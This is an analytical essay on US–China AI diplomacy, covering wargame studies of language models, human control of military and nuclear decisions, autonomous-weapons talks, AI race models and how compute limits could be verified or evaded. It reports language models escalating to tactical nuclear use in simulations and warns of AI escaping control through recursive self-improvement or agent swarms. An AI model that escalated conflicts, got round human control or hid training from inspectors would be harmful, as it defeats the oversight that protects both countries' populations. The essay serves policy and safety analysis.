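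Those models date from 2023, but results from newer ones are not reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for use on or near the battlefield. The models rarely went on to all-out nuclear war, but none ever chose to give way.

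It is hard to know how far this applies to real crises, because the models had nothing to lose and people also behave more boldly in games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) addressed part of this problem by having 214 national security experts, and then language models, play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in the specific actions they chose and in how much violence they treated as appropriate. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is worrying for any staff that might use a model to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

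No government is known to have given a language model command of its forces. The more realistic danger is that tired military staff ask a model for options and pick from a list that favors force. A human would still make the final decision, so a rule that only required human involvement would not prevent the mistake.

### Lima and the nuclear decision

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time of the statement, describes it as the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI.

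The obvious criticism is that the promise required little of either country. Hardly anyone wants to let a computer start a nuclear war, and a president who gave a machine that power would be giving away their own. The United States had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official account of its nuclear policy. The Lima statement also set up no inspections and required neither country to give up a weapon.

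Sullivan replied that no security agreement is easy to get from Beijing, which tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China publicly departed from a close partner's position by agreeing to it. The sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan has an interest in presenting it as an achievement, but the long negotiation suggests that Chinese officials did not regard it as empty.

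The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. If an AI warning system falsely reported an attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, the order would still comply with the statement. The American policy of 2022 also required a human to take part in actions critical to informing the president's decision. Extending the joint statement in the same way would be a modest next step, and neither country would give up much, since neither gains from believing a false alarm.

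### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 seemed to extend the idea from nuclear weapons to military force in general. Bessent described the understanding to CNBC the next day in several ways, as quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

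Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a much vaguer account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In it, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". According to Xinhua, the two sides "agreed" only to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua did not connect AI with military force.

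| | Lima | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" ones | AI in general |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be "involved" | Keep control |
| Status | A joint statement | An agreement between the presidents | A goal that Xi set out |

The two accounts could both be accurate, since the presidents may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported and China often publishes less than its leaders say. But Beijing could later deny having promised anything specific about its armed forces, and American officials would have no Chinese text to prove otherwise. A single sentence published by both governments, as in Lima, would remove that doubt.

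Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. A country can try to build better weapons than its rival and still agree that people should decide when to use them.

### What "major" and "involved" leave open

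Bessent's "any military decisions" would cover a great deal, including the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew might react too slowly. Neither the American nor the Chinese navy is likely to give these up, so the narrower version, with "major", is probably closer to what the presidents meant.

It would be more useful to define a "major" operation by its likely consequences than by its size. Shooting down one surveillance aircraft takes a single missile and could start a war, while a large exercise might harm nobody. Disabling an early-warning satellite or breaking into a nuclear command network might not involve any troops. "Major" could cover any attack on the other country's territory or forces, or on the satellites and networks that control its nuclear weapons. "Launched" is also ambiguous, since a commander could approve an operation and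 then leave machines to widen it.

Humans can be "involved" in very different ways. Military writers distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must approve each attack, from a human *on the loop*, who watches the machine and can stop it. An officer who only approves a plan under which 500 drones choose their own targets for a day could also be called involved. Even approving each attack may give an officer little control if the decisions have to be made quickly. Someone who must clear 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each.

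Other wordings would require more. ThePrint reported that a draft discussed in Geneva called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, proposed that people remain responsible for life-and-death decisions (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Holding someone responsible helps in court after an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone examined the target first. A practical rule would state what the responsible person must know, how long they must have to decide and whether they can still call off the attack.

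Outsiders would struggle to tell whether either country was following such a rule. A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Sullivan made the general point that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but not algorithms. The best evidence would be the weapon's records, which neither military would want to hand over. There are a few outward clues. For example, if a drone keeps finding and attacking moving targets after jamming has cut its radio link, probably nobody is controlling it. But spies would usually learn this during a war, when it would be too late to object.

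The lack of verification matters more for some decisions than for others. Neither president wants a machine to start a war, so both have good reason to keep that part of the promise without inspections. But in a battle where the enemy is jamming communications, the side that lets its drones act alone may win. Both sides would then be strongly tempted to cheat, and a promise about "involvement" would probably not last.

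### Learning from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement avoids much of this difficulty because it governs how forces behave near each other rather than their capabilities. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed, blocked and threatened one another. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

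The agreement required captains to stay well clear of the other side's ships and formations. It barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Ships had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together, and each country had to give warning, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or set a minimum distance between ships.

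American and Soviet naval officers met every year, largely out of public view, to go over recent incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped. Each navy had its own record of every encounter, so both could see that the rules were working. A captain who broke the rules could expect the same treatment in return. But the agreement did not settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

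In 2014 the United States and China joined other Pacific navies in adopting a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and their defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. Officials wrote both with crewed ships in mind. Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which the two countries could build on the 2014 texts.

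The United States and China may act more boldly against each other's drones than against crewed vessels, because nobody is likely to die, and a commander may be less sure how strongly to respond. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, in view of the American ship that had come to collect it. China returned the drone five days later. Seizing a vessel with sailors aboard would have been far more serious.

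### Two uncrewed vessels on crossing courses

In a hypothetical encounter in the South China Sea, an American and a Chinese uncrewed vessel are 4 nautical miles apart, each travelling at 20 knots. Their courses cross at a right angle, and they are on course to collide in about eight and a half minutes. The Chinese vessel is to the right of the American one, so the ordinary rules for preventing collisions require the American vessel to give way.

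Suppose the American software holds its vessel's course to keep the camera on the other vessel. When they are a mile apart, with just over two minutes left, the Chinese software classifies the American vessel as a threat and turns towards it to drive it off. The American software classifies the turn as a ramming attempt and starts jamming, which cuts the Chinese operator's radio link. The Chinese vessel then falls back on its stored instructions. If these allow self-defence, it may open fire, even though both vessels have worked as designed and nobody on either side has chosen to fight.

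Under an agreement modelled on the 1972 one, both vessels would send an agreed signal at 4 miles to show that they had no crew. The American vessel would turn right early and pass behind the other. Neither would jam the other, aim a weapons radar at it or come closer than half a mile. A vessel that lost contact with its operator would slow down, turn away and hold its fire. If something still went wrong, the navies could compare their radar recordings at their next meeting, or use a hotline if the matter was urgent.

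This proposal is much easier to verify than the Shenzhen understanding because each side could check compliance by watching what the vessels did. Neither would need to see the other's software or know whether a human was "involved", and each could respond at once if a vessel broke the rules.

The agreement would make vessels less useful for spying by requiring them to announce their presence, so both navies would want exceptions, especially for underwater craft. Beijing objects to American surveillance near China's coast and might fear that agreeing to rules for safe encounters would look like accepting it. The rules also would not stop deliberate harassment or a planned attack. They would mainly prevent accidents, which both countries have the clearest interest in avoiding.

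### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing wider rules in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of them can block a deal, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. On 21 November 2026, two days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, a conference of the parties told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The parties put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

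Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, Jurist reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted only about a dozen countries against a binding instrument, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, but the consensus rule requires more than a large majority.

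China was more welcoming, at least in public. Cedar News' *International UN talks on controlling use of autonomous weapons collapse* (2026) listed it among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. However, its support has long come with conditions. According to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), written by Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, Beijing favours a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which means after everyone has agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a UN resolution calling for progress towards binding rules. China abstained and the United States voted against it.

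China's proposed ban would also cover very little. In 2022 it said that an unacceptable weapon was one with all of these features:

- it is lethal;
- it is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene while it works;
- nobody can switch it off;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns and develops in ways that people do not expect.

The ban would not cover a drone that hunts people on its own but has an off switch, even if it often mistook civilians for soldiers. China would require "appropriate" human involvement in such weapons, which Mako thought meant something closer to supervising them than approving every strike.

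Some Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. In interviews for *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said that technology was advancing so fast that weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, particularly in countries like the United States. Such weapons may be possible, but few armed forces would want one that they could not switch off, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban.

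The United States and China are closer in practice than their votes suggest. The United States resists binding rules, while China supports them in principle, but on terms that would not restrict most of its weapons. Both want to keep autonomous weapons under some human supervision and to decide for themselves how much. They might be able to agree on a definition of that supervision, which would help the experts in Geneva but would probably fall well short of what the seven countries want.

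### The forces both countries are building

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. The next day, a memo ordered the army to set up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

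A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for Hegseth's command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October that year. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no law came in time.

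The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The mission statement that Vincent quoted doesn't mention testing or human control. The Pentagon may still attend to both, since a directive of January 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But if the timetable holds, the command will be at work before the experts in Geneva have finished their draft.

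China is building similar forces, though it publishes less about them. In December 2024 it launched the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult that can launch drones. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade did not show how well these weapons work, how much they do without an operator or how thoroughly anyone has tested them.

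The Lieber Institute's article pointed out that China has a treaty obligation to check whether new weapons comply with the laws of war, but reveals very little about how it does so. Other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are developing. This kind of uncertainty can encourage generals to skip tests. The American and Chinese militaries could reduce it by telling each other how they test autonomous weapons before using them, including who can stop a release and what happens when a weapon loses its radio link. They wouldn't have to reveal how well any particular weapon performs.

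## Limiting the race to build more powerful models

Armed forces decide how fast to put AI into weapons, but companies set the pace of the wider race to build more capable models. These companies compete with one another as well as with the rival country. If a company spends three extra months on safety, a competitor may release a better model first.

Many researchers fear that this race will produce AI that its makers cannot control. They worry most about models that do AI research. Each model could then help to build a better one, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and people might have too little time to notice and fix problems. A loss of control could harm both countries, but a country that slows down alone may fall behind without preventing it.

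### Why racing developers cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described the race as a simple game. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

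Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.9 and a Chinese team 0.6. If both take every precaution, they score −0.1 and −0.4, and the American team wins with no risk of disaster. But if the Chinese team cuts its safety to 0.5, it scores 0.1 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. The American team can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.7, the Chinese team can cut again, and so on.

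How far they go depends on how much each team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues called *enmity*, or e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − e. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When both teams know each other's capability, the weaker one stops cutting once winning would be worth no more to it than losing. If the American team's safety is s, the Chinese team can expect s(1 − e) from losing. To win, it must make up its 0.3 disadvantage by cutting its safety to just below s − 0.3, so winning is worth about s − 0.3. These are equal when

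s = 0.3/e.

If e is 1, the American team's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the American team can take every precaution and still win. It wins in every case, as it would if both teams were careful, so racing raises the risk of disaster without changing who wins.

Real teams may not know exactly how capable they or their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues treated each team's capability as a random number between 0 and µ, where a higher µ means that skill matters more than taking risks. With two teams and a µ of 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

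| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams always meant less danger. They suggested that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. The teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

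Adding competitors usually raised the chance of disaster. With five teams that knew nothing and an enmity of 0.5, it was 60% instead of zero. Friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing would do little to reduce rivalry among American companies or among Chinese ones. Other countries could also join the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Several of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety.

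### When it helps to know the rival's progress

The finding about knowledge is awkward for diplomats, since any inspection would show each side how far the other has got. But the teams in that game choose their level of safety once and can't respond later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race between two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady rate. If either firm goes above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

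Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% if they stay at the safe level. Restraint lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so it leaves both better off only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. Even then, either firm may be tempted to race ahead alone. An outcome is stable if neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing was the only stable outcome when the risk was low enough. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint were both stable, as in a stag hunt, and at high levels racing was no longer stable.

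Faster progress on safety also favoured restraint. The firms in these calculations care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh noted that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. They thought their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

Restraint was harder to sustain when the firms could hide their progress for a while before a release, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival responded. So knowing about a rival's progress can be dangerous for teams that can respond only by taking more risks, but it can help teams that are trying to keep an agreement. If the two governments want to slow the race, they will need to see more of each other's work, and it would be safest to arrange this as part of the agreement.

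People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game cannot capture the pressures on a large company, but the result suggests that a country with a long lead might make its rival more reckless.

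### Proposals to stop or slow down

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns that AI could cause human extinction. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until developers could go further safely. People would keep the AI applications they already have.

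Such an agreement would deprive both countries of the benefits of better models, and the sacrifice would be hard to make equal. If the two countries set a common ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. If every developer had to stop where it was, the United States would keep its lead, and Beijing would have little reason to accept. In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh studied, the lagging firm keeps racing until it catches up. Washington would probably find it hardest to win domestic support for letting Chinese developers do the same.

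In a looser proposal, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They wanted governments to have a working way to slow development before anyone decided whether to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

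Amodei went further on 12 September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents (AI programs that act on their own) powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to slow down together and democratic governments to coordinate safety standards. He also wanted negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main rivals, backed him.

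According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has also said that a real pause would require several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Fudan University concluded that such a pause would be impossible without both the United States and China.

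Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed a smaller trade, in which safety agreements would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). He also wants the United States to tighten its controls on technology and keep the longest lead it can.

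MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much to expect from the AI dialogue. They prefer parallel action, informed by regular meetings where experts from both countries discuss risks and safeguards. Limits might come later, once the two sides had built some trust. But parallel action suits precautions that each country would take anyway, and slowing down is not one of them. In the two-team example, the American team cuts back on safety only because the Chinese team might overtake it, so understanding the risk better would not be enough to make it stop.

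### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that fear could restrain the race without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. Each country would know that if it tried to dominate AI, its rival might sabotage or destroy its data centres. This resembles nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it expects the other to strike back. Fudenberg and Koh list this approach among the ways the two countries might sustain cooperation on AI.

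The threat to wreck a secret project would deter a country only if it were likely enough to succeed. Suppose the country would gain 10 if the project worked and lose 5 if its rival found and destroyed it. If p is the chance of being caught and stopped, the project's expected value is 10(1 − p) − 5p, which is negative only if p is above two thirds. A country that could hide its data centres well, or bury them deep enough, might take the chance.

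This kind of deterrence also needs a clear threshold for retaliation, but nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If Washington and Beijing drew the line in different places, one of them could attack a project that the other considered ordinary research. Deterrence by sabotage relies on each side's fear of the other's dominance to keep the peace, but that fear could just as easily start a war. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) argued that China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, and that this could bring the world close to nuclear war. He saw these incentives as a reason to avoid a race altogether.

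### The case for keeping the lead

Opponents of a slowdown argue mainly that the danger is exaggerated and that losing to China would be worse. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, takes the first view. Trump has called the warnings a hoax and has also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that protect established companies from newer ones. According to Garekar, he said any company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down without anyone's permission. Sacks has a point about motives, because a ceiling on training would suit companies that had already reached it. But his advice does not solve the problem the companies described, because a developer that slows down alone drops out of the race without slowing the others.

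The argument about China is stronger. In an essay that Brakel quotes, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner says, "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." The race model gives this view some support. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% when the lead is 0.3 and 90% when it is 0.1. A leader that is far ahead can be careful without falling behind, although it might choose to go faster instead.

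The United States might not be able to keep such a lead for long. Brundage and Werner wrote in *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025) that Chinese developers tended to match the best American systems within months, and that the gap had narrowed. They expected American chip restrictions to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a country's own interest, partly because it makes the country's opponent more likely to race too. If so, a policy of staying ahead above all else could shrink the lead that gives the United States time to be cautious.

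### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He added that he would not "stifle growth" in something bigger than the industrial revolution. The same day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

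Before the assembly, more than 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for binding rules to make advanced AI safer. Neither the United States nor China supported them, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

Trump repeated his refusal at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news agencies reported his words differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposing any robust regulation would rule out strict laws at home, while opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for them and perhaps for a deal between two countries.

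Other remarks suggest that Trump objects more to international bodies than to limits in general. He told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). In June 2026 his administration also used export laws to force two Anthropic models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. So Washington will halt a model it thinks is dangerous but will not agree to slow its whole industry.

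Xi sounds more cautious. In July, before his appeal in Shenzhen for human control over AI, he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But in neither case did he call for slower development. At the APEC summit he described AI and the digital economy as "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged APEC members to use AI to upgrade their industries. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

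On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with a stronger warning. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. However, the essay did not recommend slowing down, and jacquesthibs noted that some readers might see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

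Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of self-improvement that the essay warned about. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a recent Chinese safety framework also warned that AI may start to accelerate its own development. Thorbecke concluded that both countries should slow the race.

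Xi likes international rules and Trump dislikes them, but neither has offered to hold back his own country's developers, so their positions are closer than their speeches suggest. The *Qiushi* essay matters mainly because it makes the danger easier for Chinese officials to discuss.

### How to check a limit on training

Even if both presidents wanted an agreement, each would need to know whether the other was cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, pointed out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on this. Brundage and Werner expected the two countries to check compliance by tracking the use of computing power. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips running for months, which are much harder to hide than ideas.

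Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations without permission. If a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the developer needs

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 289,000 chips.

The table compares this with smaller runs. It assumes that each chip, along with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

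| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 | About 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 29,000 | About 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 289,000 | About 400 megawatts |

Someone with only 2,900 chips could still attempt the largest run, but it would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Each government would declare how many advanced chips its companies had and where they were. Only a few factories make such chips, so inspectors could compare the declarations with records of production and sales. If the records showed 3 million chips and the declarations only 2.8 million, the missing 200,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 145 days. Smuggled and broken chips would make the count less accurate. American inspectors would also need access to Chinese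 factories and to foreign suppliers' sales records.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, where they could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If an operator had secretly moved a tenth of its chips elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 30 chips, picked at random from the declared serial numbers, would find at least one missing 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). They could also look at the cabling, because chips that train one large model together need very fast connections.

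Each country could look for undeclared data centres using satellites and evidence of electricity use. A site that draws 400 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 330,000 American homes. It needs large power lines, transformers and cooling equipment, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. A 4-megawatt site would be harder to find because it could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Evidence of electricity use would also help at declared sites, for example by showing that supposedly idle chips were busy.

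None of this would reveal what a busy chip was doing. Engineers could therefore add a tamper-resistant recorder to each chip or server. It would log how many operations the chip had performed and regularly save a "fingerprint" of the model in training, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code changes if the weights change, but nobody can work out the weights from it. Inspectors could pick a short stretch of training, have the developer repeat it in a secure room, and check that it produced the same fingerprint.

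This last step needs the most new technology and the most trust. Both countries would have to fit recorders to chips already in use, and each would worry that the other had hidden a spying device in the recorders. The countries could start with counts and visits, which need little new equipment, and add the recorders later.

To cheat, a developer would have to evade all of these checks at once. It would need to secretly acquire 289,000 chips, house them somewhere inspectors didn't know about, and power them for more than three months, and a mistake at any step could expose it.

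### What a count of chips would miss

A fixed limit on computing would weaken over time because developers keep finding better algorithms that get the same performance from less of it. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years, which some 3,600 chips could perform in 100 days. Brundage and Werner cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing power. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary companies.

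A developer could also spread its chips across many sites. A hundred sites with 2,900 chips each could supply enough computing for the largest run, and each would draw only about 4 megawatts, so satellites might miss them all. The run would be slower because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data over slower connections. The developer would still need 289,000 chips, so a good count of chip production and sales could reveal what the satellites missed.

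Models that developers have already trained pose the hardest problem. A company could use thousands of copies of an existing model to search for better algorithms, without starting a large training run. From outside, this would look much like a data centre answering customers' questions. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, a limit on training alone might not slow the race much. An agreement would also have to cover what companies do with their best models, which would be far harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips in a building.

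A cruder limit, such as a cap on total computing capacity, might avoid some of these problems. A post on the blog Continuations argued that even a coarse agreement would significantly delay recursive self-improvement, which depends on adding enormous amounts of computing capacity. A cap would limit both training and automated research, but it would also restrict useful services, a serious drawback for countries counting on AI for economic growth.

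### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of a limit often point to nuclear arms control, since the United States and the Soviet Union restrained their arms race while remaining enemies. At a press conference in July 2026, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz presented the Rome Declaration, part of an appeal by Nobel laureates to slow both the AI and the nuclear arms races. He warned that AI was "developing faster than humans can comprehend", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

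Brundage and Werner suggested learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to find out how well their instruments worked. In a modest AI version, each country could carry out a harmless training run while visitors from the other tried to estimate the run's size from the chips, the electricity and the records. Both would learn which methods worked before they had to rely on them.

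Sceptics reply that AI leaves a much smaller physical trace than nuclear weapons do. Building a bomb requires rare materials and specialised plants, and testing one causes tremors that other countries can detect. The chips used to train AI models also have everyday commercial uses, such as recommending films and answering customers' questions. A developer can copy a trained model's weights onto a few disks and carry them out of the building.

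This objection is convincing for small projects, but much less so for the biggest ones, because a 400-megawatt data centre is easier to spot than many weapons factories. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could count launchers but not warheads. A limit on large training runs would likewise restrict the part of AI development that inspectors can measure. The Continuations post answers the complaint that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other by noting that Washington and Moscow didn't either.

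Secret violations might be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than they were for nuclear treaties. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by hiding a few. A hidden AI project could matter much more if it let one country improve its models faster and faster. Negotiating an agreement in time would also be difficult. Arms-control treaties took years to negotiate, while Amodei was warning of dangers less than a year away. The Council on Foreign Relations listed lack of time among the obstacles to a verified pause.

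Inspectors could miss some violations, as long as they were likely to catch a big one before the violator benefited from it. If they had a 50% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they would have an 88% chance of finding it within three months, before a 100-day run finished. A violator could try to finish in 50 days instead, but that would take about 579,000 chips and twice as much power as the 100-day run.

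## Warning each other about AI incidents

A government gives up much less by warning a rival of an accident than by limiting its own AI industry. It can keep its models and refuse inspections, as long as it quickly tells the other country when something goes wrong. The other country can then protect itself and is less likely to mistake a malfunction or a crime for an attack.

Bessent proposed an alert system on 20 September 2026, and both governments accepted it within a week. He called it a "notification mechanism", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc reported that Bessent presented it as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty.

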